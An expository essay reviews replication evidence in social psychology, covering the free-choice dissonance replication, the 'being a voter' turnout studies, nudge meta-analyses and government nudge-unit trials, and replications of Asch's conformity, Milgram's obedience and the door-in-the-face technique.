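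The results fit well with self-persuasion, in which people are persuaded by arguments they think up themselves, because it requires neither discomfort nor a free choice. A student who has never considered what a university might do with more money may come up with a decent reason and be slightly moved by it. Some students may also have rated the policy a little higher to look consistent on the questionnaire, although the team excluded those who had worked out the study's purpose.

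A third possible explanation is self-perception, Daryl Bem's proposal that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Vaidis and colleagues argue against it because it involves no discomfort, whereas students who wrote for the policy reported more discomfort than the neutral group (d = 0.22) and more inner conflict (d = 0.58). The missing effect of choice is a problem for self-perception too. An observer would learn little about someone's opinions from an essay they were told to write, so essays that students chose to write should have changed their attitudes more.

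Students said the task was uncomfortable, but this doesn't show that the discomfort changed anyone's mind. If it had, adjusting for discomfort should have narrowed the gap in attitudes between students who wrote the policy essay and those who wrote the neutral one. Instead, the gap grew from 0.46 points to 0.51, and to 0.63 after adjusting for conflict. Among students who had freely written for the policy, those who felt most uncomfortable were the least favourable to it, perhaps because the firmest opponents disliked the task most.

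Defenders of dissonance can explain the same pattern by the order of the questions. The students described their feelings only after giving their attitudes, and someone who has already changed their mind may remember the task as less unpleasant. The experiment was not designed to settle this. A better test would compare the essay writers with students who think up the same arguments without contradicting themselves, for example because they have no opinion on the policy.

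### Whether the students felt too free

The choice result drew the most objections. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who had been told to write the essay still rated their freedom at 4.44, near the middle of the scale. If that was enough freedom to cause dissonance, both groups would have changed their attitudes, and comparing them would be uninformative.

Some of the replicators responded in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They collected 61 earlier studies that had reported perceived choice and agreed that their own low-choice group felt freer than usual. But they pointed out that nine of those studies had even higher ratings in that group and were still interpreted as support for dissonance theory. Sleegers and colleagues also suspect this literature of being full of false positives, so they can't rely on nine of its positive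 results to show that the effect survives high perceived choice.

Their other argument is better. Researchers have never agreed on whether dissonance rises steadily with perceived choice or appears only above some threshold. If it rises steadily, a difference of two points on a nine-point scale should have produced some difference in attitudes. The objection therefore holds only if there is a threshold, and if it is low enough that most students who were simply told to write had already passed it.

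Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student reported feeling, regardless of group. Students who wrote in favour of the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom. They conclude that perceived choice is crucial after all.

This brings back the confounding that random assignment was meant to prevent. Sleegers and colleagues note that students with strong opinions may feel less free when they have to argue against them, and may also be harder to persuade. That would produce the same correlation even if feeling free had no effect. The reanalysis also found that students in the neutral group who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory doesn't explain. And when the experimenters used random assignment to raise perceived choice, attitudes did not change.

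### Engagement, topic and procedure

A broader defence of original findings is that participants in large replications don't care enough. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, reviewed 36 multi-site projects and counted four successes and 27 complete failures. These projects often discarded 20–40% of their data, and many manipulations had failed. They suggest that researchers testing their own theory work to engage participants, while those who contribute a small share of a huge dataset want to finish quickly. They admit they cannot prove this. Baumeister also has a stake in the question, because the disputed findings include his work on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply.

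In an article that came out before the dissonance replication, Baumeister and colleagues argue that a failed replication counts against a finding only if the manipulation worked. The dissonance replication met that condition. The replication team excluded about 22% of the students it recruited, mostly because they were not going to be students at the same university the next year or had guessed the purpose of the study, neither of which is a sign of boredom. About one in ten of the remaining students refused to write the essay or ignored its instructions, and leaving them out made no material difference to the results.

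If participants had been bored, the essay would also have had a weaker effect. Five minutes of writing shifted students' attitudes and made them feel conflicted, so anyone who blames boredom has to explain why they were engaged enough for the essay to affect them but too disengaged for choice to matter. Baumeister and colleagues also found that none of the complete failures in their review included live interaction. The dissonance replication did, but only a short scripted exchange.

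The topic is another possible explanation. In a pretest of 15 policies, students often thought the changes were unlikely, and a student who doesn't believe that fees will rise may not mind arguing for an increase. Students also opposed higher fees so strongly that there was a limit to how far their views might shift. But the team had chosen fees because students in most places cared about and opposed them, and several classic dissonance experiments had used the same topic. The ratings were also sensitive enough to detect the essay's effect.

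Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that the unrelated task at the start may have made the essay seem less important, that the essays may have been too long, and that students may have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a short task can eliminate dissonance, dissonance must be rare in ordinary life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else. They also argue that blaming the pandemic should have removed the effect of the essay as well. This second argument works only if the essay's effect was due to dissonance. If it was due to self-persuasion, relieving the discomfort would have left it intact.

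Each of these explanations could be right. Sleegers and colleagues worry that researchers can always find another, because people can supposedly also relieve dissonance by deciding that the issue is trivial or by denying responsibility. They ask whether anyone would have complained about essay length if the replication had succeeded.

The earlier studies do little to ease that worry. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 experiments that varied choice and used this kind of essay, with a median of 13.5 people per condition. Apart from their own replication, none was preregistered. With groups that small, two conditions must differ by about d = 0.79 to reach significance. The larger meta-analytic average is 0.81, almost exactly the minimum for significance in a typical study. That could be a coincidence, but we would expect roughly the same result if journals had published mainly significant findings.

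### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Dissonance may not appear even when people make real sacrifices, which a five-minute essay doesn't require. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint responding to the replication, brings together research on military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies. It reports that coerced or effortful participation does not lead people to justify what they went through, that hazing does not predict greater solidarity, and that cults tend not to survive a failed prophecy. The last finding contrasts with *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book Festinger co-wrote about a group that expected the world to end and supposedly became more committed when it didn't.

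Conscripts have no choice, so if dissonance requires choice, their attitudes should not change. The conscription findings therefore count more against the view that inconsistency alone is enough. Fraternity members do choose to join, which makes hazing a better test of the choice-based theory, but students who go through harsh hazing may differ from those who don't. Unlike the essay experiments, none of this research varies choice at random. Still, it does not support the idea that higher stakes would produce the effect.

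### Whether the effect exists somewhere else

The remaining defence is that the effect depends on a hidden moderator. If that moderator differs between laboratories, some should find the effect and others shouldn't.

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) measured how much psychological effects vary between places. They tried to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, running each study in about half of the samples. Fifteen findings replicated, and the median effect fell from d = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

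Klein and colleagues measured variation between sites with tau, the standard deviation of the true effects after allowing for chance differences between samples. Tau exceeded 0.20 for only one of the 28 findings and was around 0.10 for eight others. If an effect averages zero and tau is 0.10, about 95% of sites have a true effect between −0.2 and 0.2, so a true effect of 0.8 at any site is very unlikely. The variation was mostly among the largest effects, and only one effect close to zero overall varied significantly. Results differed little between online and laboratory studies, or between Western, rich, industrialised countries and others.

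Vaidis and colleagues found no significant variation between laboratories in the dissonance data (p = 0.07), even though several of the teams had obtained the classic result before. Each laboratory contributed only about a hundred students, so the test could have missed small differences, but large ones would be much harder to miss. Suppose the 38 laboratories were equally large, and choice had an effect of 0.81 in some and none in the rest. An overall effect of at most 0.04 would then mean that at most about two laboratories had the effect.

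Culture could still matter in subtler ways. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to test whether the effects in the same data depend on how individualistic a country is and how people see themselves in relation to others.

*Many Labs 2* is a limited guide here. The findings it tested were not chosen at random, and Baumeister and colleagues object that many of its tasks take a minute or two and need little involvement. More importantly, comparing sites cannot reveal a change since 1983 that has affected all of them.

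Pauer, Linne and Erb suggest that a modern student may never feel properly compelled, because consent forms now tell participants that they can leave at any time and people are used to "choosing" to accept cookies on websites. Sleegers and colleagues are sympathetic, but they point out that researchers were still publishing successful experiments of this kind in the late 2010s. Those experiments had only about 20 to 26 people per condition, too few to show that the effect had lasted.

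A new experiment could test this by making one group feel far less free to refuse, much as Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested a revised protocol in the need-for-cognition dispute. Ethics committees may limit how far researchers can go. If the effect returns only when students feel they cannot refuse, the 1983 result may have been accurate for Croyle and Cooper's students, but it would not reliably predict how people respond when told they can say no.

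## Nudges and voting prompts: published trials compared with all trials

Many attempts to influence people involve no reasons, unlike the dissonance experiments, in which essay writers had to think up reasons for a policy. If an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, more of them will usually save than if they had to sign up, even if nobody changes their mind about saving. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the name "nudge" for this kind of influence. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) describes nudges as changes to the design of a choice that steer people towards desirable behaviour while leaving them free to choose.

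Nudges are meant to change behaviour directly, whereas arguments are meant to change what people think, which may or may not change what they do. Researchers can therefore often measure a nudge's effect from records of who voted, enrolled or paid, instead of asking people's opinions. This makes demand effects less of a worry, because it is harder to please an experimenter by voting than by ticking a box. Small samples and selective publication are just as much of a problem, but for nudges, researchers have been able to measure that problem directly by comparing published trials with a complete set that includes the unpublished ones.

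### Asking people about "being a voter"

One of the best-known voting prompts changes a few words in a survey. In *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) asked people ten questions about an upcoming election, such as how important it was to them "to be a voter". Others got the same questions with "to vote" instead. Neither version gave a reason to vote. Bryan and colleagues argued that the noun makes voting a chance to be a certain kind of person.

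In the first of three experiments, 34 people rated their interest in registering to vote. The noun group averaged 4.4 out of 5, and the verb group averaged 3.4. The other two experiments used official turnout records. Among 88 Californians surveyed just before the 2008 presidential election, 95.5% of the noun group and 81.8% of the verb group voted. Among 214 people in New Jersey before the 2009 election for governor, turnout was 89.9% in the noun group and 79.0% in the verb group.

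The psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *Subtle word change affects election participation* (2011), quoted the researchers' description of these results as "among the largest experimental effects ever observed on objectively measured voter turnout". The effects were far larger than campaigners usually achieve. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, compared them with the average effects in earlier field experiments, where a single piece of non-partisan mail raised turnout by about half a percentage point and a live call from a volunteer raised it by 2.9 points.

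The California percentages also come from only 44 people in each group, with two non-voters in the noun group and eight in the verb group. With samples this small, the difference in turnout had to reach about 13 points in California and nearly 10 in New Jersey to be significant, and both results barely did. If the true effect had been three points, the New Jersey experiment would have had about a 9% chance of finding a significant result.

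Neither turnout experiment had a group that answered no questions about voting, as noted in a 2011 post on the political science blog Good Authority. Without such a group, it is unclear whether the noun encouraged people to vote or the verb put them off.

### Primaries, and an objection to them

Gerber and colleagues ran a much larger version before the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Callers read the questions to registered voters over the phone, reaching 2,236 people with the noun wording and 2,232 with the verb. Turnout was 30.1% in the noun group and 31.1% in the verb group. The 95% confidence interval for the noun's effect was −3.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

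The experiment also had comparison groups that the original lacked. Callers asked some people only about their grocery shopping, and gave others a short reminder that many citizens were expected to vote. The reminder raised turnout by 2.1 percentage points compared with the grocery question. The noun and verb surveys raised it by 0.9 and 1.3 points, and neither increase was significant. So a phone message could raise turnout among these voters, and the longer surveys had no clear advantage over the short reminder. The noun group gave more positive answers to seven of the ten questions, so people did not miss the difference in wording.

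Bryan, Walton and Dweck (2016), in *Psychologically authentic versus inauthentic replication attempts*, replied that this was not a proper test. They argued that people want to be "a voter" only when the election feels important. Nearly half of the primaries were uncontested, and fewer than one in ten were competitive enough to get much public attention. The timing also differed, since the original participants answered the day before the election or early on election day, whereas Gerber's callers worked over four days.

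Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Bryan et al*, objected that the 2011 paper did not mention that the effect required a high-profile election. They also pointed out that campaigners usually find it harder to raise turnout in such elections, because most people are going to vote anyway. In California, 18.2% of the verb group did not vote. For the noun wording to raise turnout by 13.7 points, three quarters of the people who would otherwise have stayed at home would have had to vote.

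Their data also allow a rough check of both objections. The noun's effect was 0.2 points both in districts where a primary was decided by less than five points and among people who finished the survey the day before the election. The standard errors were 2.7 and 2.5 points, so neither check rules out a modest effect, but both make an effect of eleven points very unlikely.

### The 2019 reanalysis

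Gerber, Huber and Fang published a second replication in 2018, with 3,078 people online. This time they used the 2015 elections for governor in Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi and for mayor of Houston, and again reported no effect. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalysed the data that Gerber, Huber and Fang had posted and concluded that the experiment had replicated the original finding.

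They argue that, in general, replicators have as much freedom to choose an analysis as original researchers do. Replicators also have a reason to prefer finding no effect, because overturning a famous result attracts more attention than confirming it. Preregistration doesn't fully solve this, since someone can preregister an analysis that is unlikely to detect an effect.

Bryan and colleagues objected to the statistical models in the 2018 paper by Gerber, Huber and Fang. The models adjusted for personal details, survey dates and whether each participant had voted in 15 earlier elections, and let these adjustments differ by state. That made 120 variables, 25 of which the software dropped as redundant. Past voting predicts future voting well, so adjusting for it is sensible. But Bryan and colleagues found that, with so many overlapping variables, about 7% of participants had an unduly large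 influence on the estimated effect.

To avoid picking a favourable model of their own, they ran a specification curve, which reports the results of every analysis they considered reasonable. Across 270 models, the median effect was 3.6 points. They then reran all the models 10,000 times, randomly shuffling the noun and verb labels each time. Only 1.5% of the shuffles produced a median that large. When they added 930 models that reflected the replicators' choices, the median fell to 2.9 points.

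They also objected to including people who had answered on election day, possibly after voting, or three days before, early enough that any boost in motivation might have worn off by election day. Among people who answered one or two days before, the median effect was 4.2 points, and 216 of 218 models gave a significant result. The two exceptions used exactly the replicators' set of variables.

That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 218 models use the same people. If the noun group happened to contain more keen voters, nearly every model would show an effect. The two-day window is also questionable. Bryan and colleagues argue that only the data from the day before the election come close to a direct replication, and they chose the two-day window after running a machine-learning analysis of the results.

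For the day before alone, a simple comparison gives 5.8 points with p = 0.036, but that p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07, which is not significant. They defend the one-tailed test because the original study had predicted the direction, and note that a textbook Gerber co-wrote recommends such tests for treatments like this. Their defence is reasonable, but the evidence is still borderline.

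Even if the reanalysis is right, the median effects of 2.9 to 4.2 points are only about a fifth to two fifths of the original estimates.

### The presidential election

The third replication addressed most of the objections. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) preregistered an experiment for the 2016 presidential election and reported it in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*. They surveyed people online the day before the vote in seven states, including California and New Jersey. Turnout was 75.9% in the noun group, 78.5% in the verb group, and 77.8% among people who answered questions about shopping.

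| Election | When people answered | People in noun and verb groups | Turnout in verb group | Noun minus verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 president, California | Day before or election morning | 88 | 82% | +13.7 points |
| 2009 governor, New Jersey | Day before or election morning | 214 | 79% | +10.9 points |
| 2014 primaries, three states | Four days before the election | 4,468 | 31% | −1.0 point |
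| 2015 governor or mayor, four places | Three days before until polls closed | 3,078 | 44% | −2 points, as first reported |
| 2016 president, seven states | Day before | 1,678 | 79% | −2.6 points |

Gerber and colleagues say their confidence interval excludes the original effects, but the intervals they print are one-sided and have no real upper limit, so they can't exclude a large positive effect. However, the standard error of 2.0 points implies a two-sided interval from about −6.5 to 1.3 points, which excludes both the original estimates and the medians from the reanalysis.

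The results for individual states show how easily a small sample could have produced the original finding. In Ohio, where 223 people took part, turnout was 10.7 points higher in the noun group. The 2009 New Jersey experiment had almost the same result and number of participants. In California, where 290 people took part, the noun group's turnout was 9.8 points lower. A researcher who ran the experiment only in Ohio could have published a large effect. When Gerber and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and past voting, both differences shrank by more than half and neither was significant.

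There is still some room for disagreement. Unlike the original surveys, the 2016 survey didn't screen out people who had already voted early, although the team left out anyone who had voted by mail in 2014. In the three states with close races, the estimate was 0.8 points with a standard error of 2.9, so an effect of four points is still possible there. The 2020 paper doesn't cite the reanalysis, so its readers would not learn that anyone disputes the second replication. FORRT's replication atlas entry for the 2011 paper, *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, records both the second and third replications as failed, based on their abstracts.

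A fair way to combine the evidence is to include only people surveyed the day before a general election, which addresses most of Bryan and colleagues' objections. The estimated effects are then 5.8 percentage points for the 2015 elections and −2.6 for 2016. Their precision-weighted average is about zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.4 points either side. An effect of eleven points is no longer credible, but an effect of two or three points still is and, if real, would be worthwhile because changing a few words costs almost nothing.

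### The average nudge

Researchers have tested hundreds of prompts besides the voter wording. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges of all kinds and found an average of d = 0.43, a little below a medium effect. They reported moderate publication bias but still concluded that nudges change behaviour.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a Bayesian method that averages over several models of how journals select results. Their corrected average was 0.04, about a tenth of the other team's, according to Replication Index's review of the dispute, *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

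According to The Conversation's *Nudge theory doesn't work after all, says new evidence review*, the original meta-analysis also appeared to include studies with faked data, and some researchers called for its retraction for that reason. Correcting for publication bias cannot fix this problem.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower topic in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* and also found that the evidence for an effect disappeared after they adjusted for publication bias. František Bartoš co-wrote both this paper and the 2022 correction, so the two are not fully independent.

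Several critics replied that the debate should not focus on the average. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argued that the results behind the 0.43 have too little in common for any average to mean much. The same objection applies equally to the 0.04. Suppose one nudge in ten has a real effect of 0.4 and the other nine have none. The average effect is 0.04, but a government that picked the one that works would still get a useful result.

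Maier and colleagues accept part of this. In their letter, quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*, they say that effects vary in every area except finance, so some nudges may work even if the average is near zero. They again called this variation an important issue in their reply to Data Colada, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*.

We often can't tell from the published literature alone whether a large effect comes from the one nudge in ten that works or from one of the other nine that appeared to work by chance. Defaults, as in the pension example, are the usual candidates for a nudge that works. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues argue that no single intervention will work everywhere, and that researchers should study the mechanisms behind nudges to predict where each will work.

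### Every trial from two nudge units

All these corrections have to guess at the missing studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) includes them. Governments have set up teams, known as nudge units, to test nudges in public services. Two of the largest in the United States, the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, gave DellaVigna and Linos every trial they had run, whatever the result. The 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people.

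DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with nudge trials from academic journals, which they took from two earlier meta-analyses. The outcome was take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged. In the journal trials, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points. This was a third of the control groups' take-up, which implies a control rate of about 26%. In the nudge units' trials, the average increase was 1.4 percentage points.

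The archive is missing three numbers. In the supplement, DellaVigna and Linos explain that one trial report listed a nudge's effect as not significant without giving a number, so they entered it as zero. For two others, they had to read the effect off a graph. Null results sometimes got less attention even in government reports not written for journals, but three missing numbers could hardly change the average.

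DellaVigna and Linos considered three possible reasons for the 7.3-point gap. Journals may select for significant results, academic trials may have too little statistical power, and academics may test different kinds of nudges. Their model estimates that selective publication, made worse by low power, explains about 70% of the gap, or 5.1 points. Differences in the nudges, such as their topic and the psychological mechanism they rely on, explain most of the other 2.2 points.

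Low power has no separate share because it inflates the published average only when journals prefer significant results. Suppose take-up is 26% without a nudge, and the nudge raises it by 1.4 percentage points, the nudge units' average. In a trial with 500 people per group, an increase must be at least about 5.4 points to be significant, and the chance of a significant result is about 8%. If journals publish only significant increases, the average published effect will be about 6.7 points, nearly five times the true one. Published effects could therefore be several times too large even if no one had tested an unusually good nudge.

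The 70% comes from a model of how journals select results, and a different model could give a different share. But DellaVigna and Linos can check their correction against trials that never went through that selection. Subtracting 5.1 points from the journal average leaves 3.6, more than twice the nudge units' average, so differences between the nudges must still explain a substantial part of the gap.

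Some of those differences probably favour the academics. A researcher can design an ambitious nudge and choose where to try it, while a nudge unit has to work within what a government agency will allow. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos suggest that these institutional constraints also affect other large-scale programmes. A complete archive can show how much selective publication inflates the published average, but its nudges may be weaker than the best possible ones.

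The archive also softens the disagreement over Maier's correction. An increase of 1.4 percentage points from a starting rate of 26% is about d = 0.04, the same as the corrected average that Maier and colleagues described as no evidence that nudges work. The match is partly luck, since the two datasets cover different nudges and outcomes. But DellaVigna and Linos's trials are large enough to show that an average effect of this size is real. For every million letters sent, a 1.4-point increase would mean 14,000 more people acting, and rewording a letter costs very little.

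DellaVigna and Linos also asked academics and practitioners to predict the nudge units' results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but people who worked on nudges were almost perfectly calibrated, perhaps because they had seen the unpublished trials.

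## Conformity, obedience and the door-in-the-face request

Three older findings about social influence have replicated better than the dissonance effect or the voter-wording effect. People often go along with a group that is plainly wrong, they follow an experimenter's instructions to give someone painful shocks, and they agree to a favour more readily after refusing a bigger one. These findings are about compliance, because the researchers recorded what participants said or did in front of the people pressing them and mostly didn't check what participants privately thought.

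### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of men which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each group had one real participant and six to eight confederates, who were secretly working for Asch. On some trials, nearly all the confederates named the same wrong line aloud before the participant's turn. The 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these trials.

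Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's procedure with 210 people recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Each sat with five confederates and answered fifth out of six. Participants almost never made a mistake when the group was right, but they gave a wrong answer 33% of the time when it was wrong. Franzen and Mader say in PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* that they had thought Asch's findings were overstated, and they had expected a much weaker result.

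They call the result a perfect replication, which slightly overstates it. Their test seems to have compared the averages for 18 trials across the two studies, too few to detect a modest difference. Errors ranged from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which lines the researchers use. No participants judged the lines alone, so some errors on the harder trials may have been honest mistakes rather than conformity.

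Other replications give a lower figure. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that found an average error rate of 25% in 44 close replications. That is about two thirds of Asch's rate, a drop similar to that in the successfully replicated online experiments, which kept 70% of their original size. At least one replication clearly failed. Perrin and Spencer (1980) tested British science and engineering students and recorded only one conforming answer in 396 critical trials. The atlas entry for Asch's work, FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, lists only two replications, both successful, which makes the record look more consistent than it is.

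Franzen and Mader also paid half their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of a 20-franc fee. Wrong answers fell from 33% without this bonus to 25% with it. Someone who switches to the right answer for a franc probably knew it already, so about a quarter of the conforming answers look like pure public compliance. The rest are ambiguous, since a franc may be too little to make up for looking foolish.

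Earlier experiments with payment gave mixed results. In 1996, Baron and colleagues offered 20 dollars to the most accurate participants. The offer roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. Their sample was small, but the pattern makes sense, because people who can't tell which answer is right have good reason to use other people's answers as evidence, and more reason when money is at stake.

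The Bern participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power. Franzen and Mader randomised whether the confederates said yes or no to each question. On average, agreement was 38 percentage points higher when the confederates said yes. The difference ranged from 23 points (more power for the federal government) to 48 (more liberties for citizens).

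Franzen and Mader find this 38-point gap astonishingly close to the 33% error rate, but the two numbers measure different things. The error rate measures departures from a correct answer that almost everyone gives when the group gives it too, while the 38 points are the difference in yes answers between people whose group pushed them towards yes and people whose group pushed them towards no. If half the participants would have said yes in private, a rise to 69% under one group and a fall to 31% under the other would produce the same gap, with each group swaying only 19 people in a hundred. This is still a large effect, but the questions were general and moderate, and Franzen and Mader note that people may conform less on issues they care about.

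### Milgram's shocks

Stanley Milgram's participants came to Yale in the early 1960s for what they thought was a study of memory. The experimenter told them to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for each wrong answer, going up one switch at a time to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In one version, according to The Psychologist, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

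With only 40 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the 65% obedience rate runs from about 50% to 78%. But very few participants gave the maximum voltage when they could choose the level themselves, according to Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. The effect of the experimenter's instructions was therefore far too large to be due to sampling error.

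Nobody can ethically repeat Milgram's whole procedure today, so in 2009 Jerry Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts, around the point where the learner first demands to be let out. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today* explains that he chose this point because 79% of Milgram's participants who continued past it went on to the end. Burger reported that 70% of his participants were prepared to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. With 40 people in each group, that difference isn't statistically significant. If 79% of those willing to continue had also finished, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, but no one can test whether people today would behave like Milgram's participants after 150 volts.

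Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment in Poland, described in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015*. PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated* reports that 90% of the 80 participants went "all the way to the maximum level", which was the tenth switch, compared with the thirtieth in Milgram's study. Some of them might have refused a later switch, so the 90% doesn't show that Poles in 2015 were more obedient than Americans in the 1960s.

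The newest Polish experiment, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), also used ten switches and left out the learner's final demand for release. It again found 90% obedience in the standard condition. Among participants who had first taught the learner the material, 77.5% obeyed. With 40 people per condition, this 12.5-point gap was not significant; it would have had to be about 16 points. Although samples of this size can show that most participants obey, they are too small to show what makes them obey less. The researchers screened out volunteers who seemed likely to handle stress badly, which may have raised obedience if distress is one reason people stop.

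### Whether participants believed in the shocks

A more serious criticism is that participants may have suspected that nobody was being hurt, in which case we can learn much less from their obedience. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study from Milgram's archive by his assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 variations of Milgram's experiment, participants who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

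Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that the team used 656 questionnaires, and that participants who believed the shocks were real were about two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter as those who didn't. Across all the variations, 56% of participants refused at some point. This doesn't contradict the 65% obedience figure, because Milgram designed some variations to make refusing easier.

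Interviews recorded straight after the sessions give similar evidence. Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 of them, and The Psychologist reports that 72% of the obedient participants said the learner hadn't really been harmed. But people who had just obeyed orders to give 450-volt shocks had an obvious motive to deny causing harm. The questionnaires have a similar weakness, because participants filled them in after learning that the shocks were fake.

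Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, reject the idea that disbelief explains the results. Writing in Scientific American, they say that participants overwhelmingly reported believing in the shocks, with very similar levels of belief among the obedient and the disobedient. They also point to how upset many participants were. The two teams disagree partly about who counts as a believer. Perry and colleagues compare full believers with everyone else, so a participant who thought the shocks were probably real counts as a doubter. Doubt probably did raise obedience somewhat, but it's hard to see why people who were sure the shocks were fake would sweat and tremble.

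Recordings of Milgram's sessions also suggest that "obedience" does not fully describe what participants did. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes Kaposi and Sumeghy's study of 136 tapes. Participants had to complete five steps for every shock, including reading out a question and announcing the voltage. None of those who went to 450 volts followed every step throughout, and as a group they broke the rules in 48.4% of sequences. The most common violation was reading the next question while the learner screamed.

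People who eventually quit broke the rules in only 30.6% of sequences before they stopped. Timing may explain some of the gap between them and the obedient participants, since violations increased as the protests got louder and quitters missed many of the later shocks. Still, the obedient participants kept pressing the lever while breaking the rules of the memory test that was supposed to justify the shocks, and the tapes can't show whether they did so out of panic, doubt or something else.

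### A large request, then a smaller one

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues published the door-in-the-face technique in 1975. SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* describes how they asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Some students first heard a much larger request, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. After refusing it, half of these students agreed to the zoo trip, compared with one in six of those asked only about the zoo.

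Cialdini's explanation is reciprocity: the person asking has made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one too. Alternatively, a zoo trip may just sound easy next to two years of volunteering. To test this, the team described the large request to a third group without asking them to do it. A quarter of that group agreed to the trip, compared with half of those who had first been asked to volunteer. That favours reciprocity, but with 24 students per group, the difference is not significant.

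On paper, this study resembles the voter experiments. The main comparison was 12 of 24 students against 4 of 24, a difference of 33 percentage points, which was only just above the 27 or so needed for significance. A sceptic would reasonably have expected the effect to shrink or vanish in a replication.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered direct replication in Germany, reported in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*. Students were again more likely to agree to a smaller request after refusing a large one. FORRT's atlas entry, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, quotes the team as finding compliance rates "similarly high" to those of 1975. A small sample makes an inflated estimate likely, but sometimes the estimate is still about right.

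Medical Xpress (2012) reports research by Feeley and colleagues, who found that the door-in-the-face technique gets people to agree but is far less successful at getting them to give money. The effect can last beyond the conversation, however. The reference publisher EBSCO describes an experiment in which more of the people who had first refused the large request also turned up to volunteer.

### Why these effects may have lasted

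One explanation is pressure from someone who is present. Milgram thought participants dreaded seeming rude if they quit in front of the experimenter. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience* cites Künstler's (2024) comparison of versions of the procedure. About 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with 55% in versions where they couldn't. The versions also differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

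The great majority of Milgram's participants resisted when two peers refused, but in Burger's experiment, seeing one other person refuse had no apparent effect, according to a passage quoted in Econlib (2017).

Live contact can't be the whole explanation, because the dissonance replication also had an experimenter in the room, and giving students a free choice made no difference to their attitudes. The strength of the treatments may also matter. Five people contradicting your eyesight is a much bigger intervention than changing "to vote" to "to be a voter". But a brief treatment can work too, since the door-in-the-face technique adds only one extra request.

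A third difference is what the researchers measured, and when:

| Finding | Source of pressure | Outcome | Timing | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asch's lines | A group in the room | Answer given aloud | Seconds later | Mostly held, often smaller |
| Milgram's shocks | Experimenter in the room | Pressing a switch | At once | Held up to about 150 volts |
| Door-in-the-face | Person asking | Saying yes | At once | Held |
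| Free choice and dissonance | Experimenter in the room | Attitude questionnaire | After the essay | No effect |
| "Being a voter" | Survey wording | Official turnout | Usually within days | No clear effect |

In the three findings that held up in replication, participants responded directly to whoever was pressuring them. In the other two, the influence had to change an attitude or last until people decided whether to vote. The dissonance replication measured both compliance and attitude change. About 89% of the students who were free to refuse still wrote in favour of a policy they opposed, but having that choice had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

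This pattern is plausible, but I could not have proposed it before seeing the results, and five cases are too few to distinguish between the explanations.

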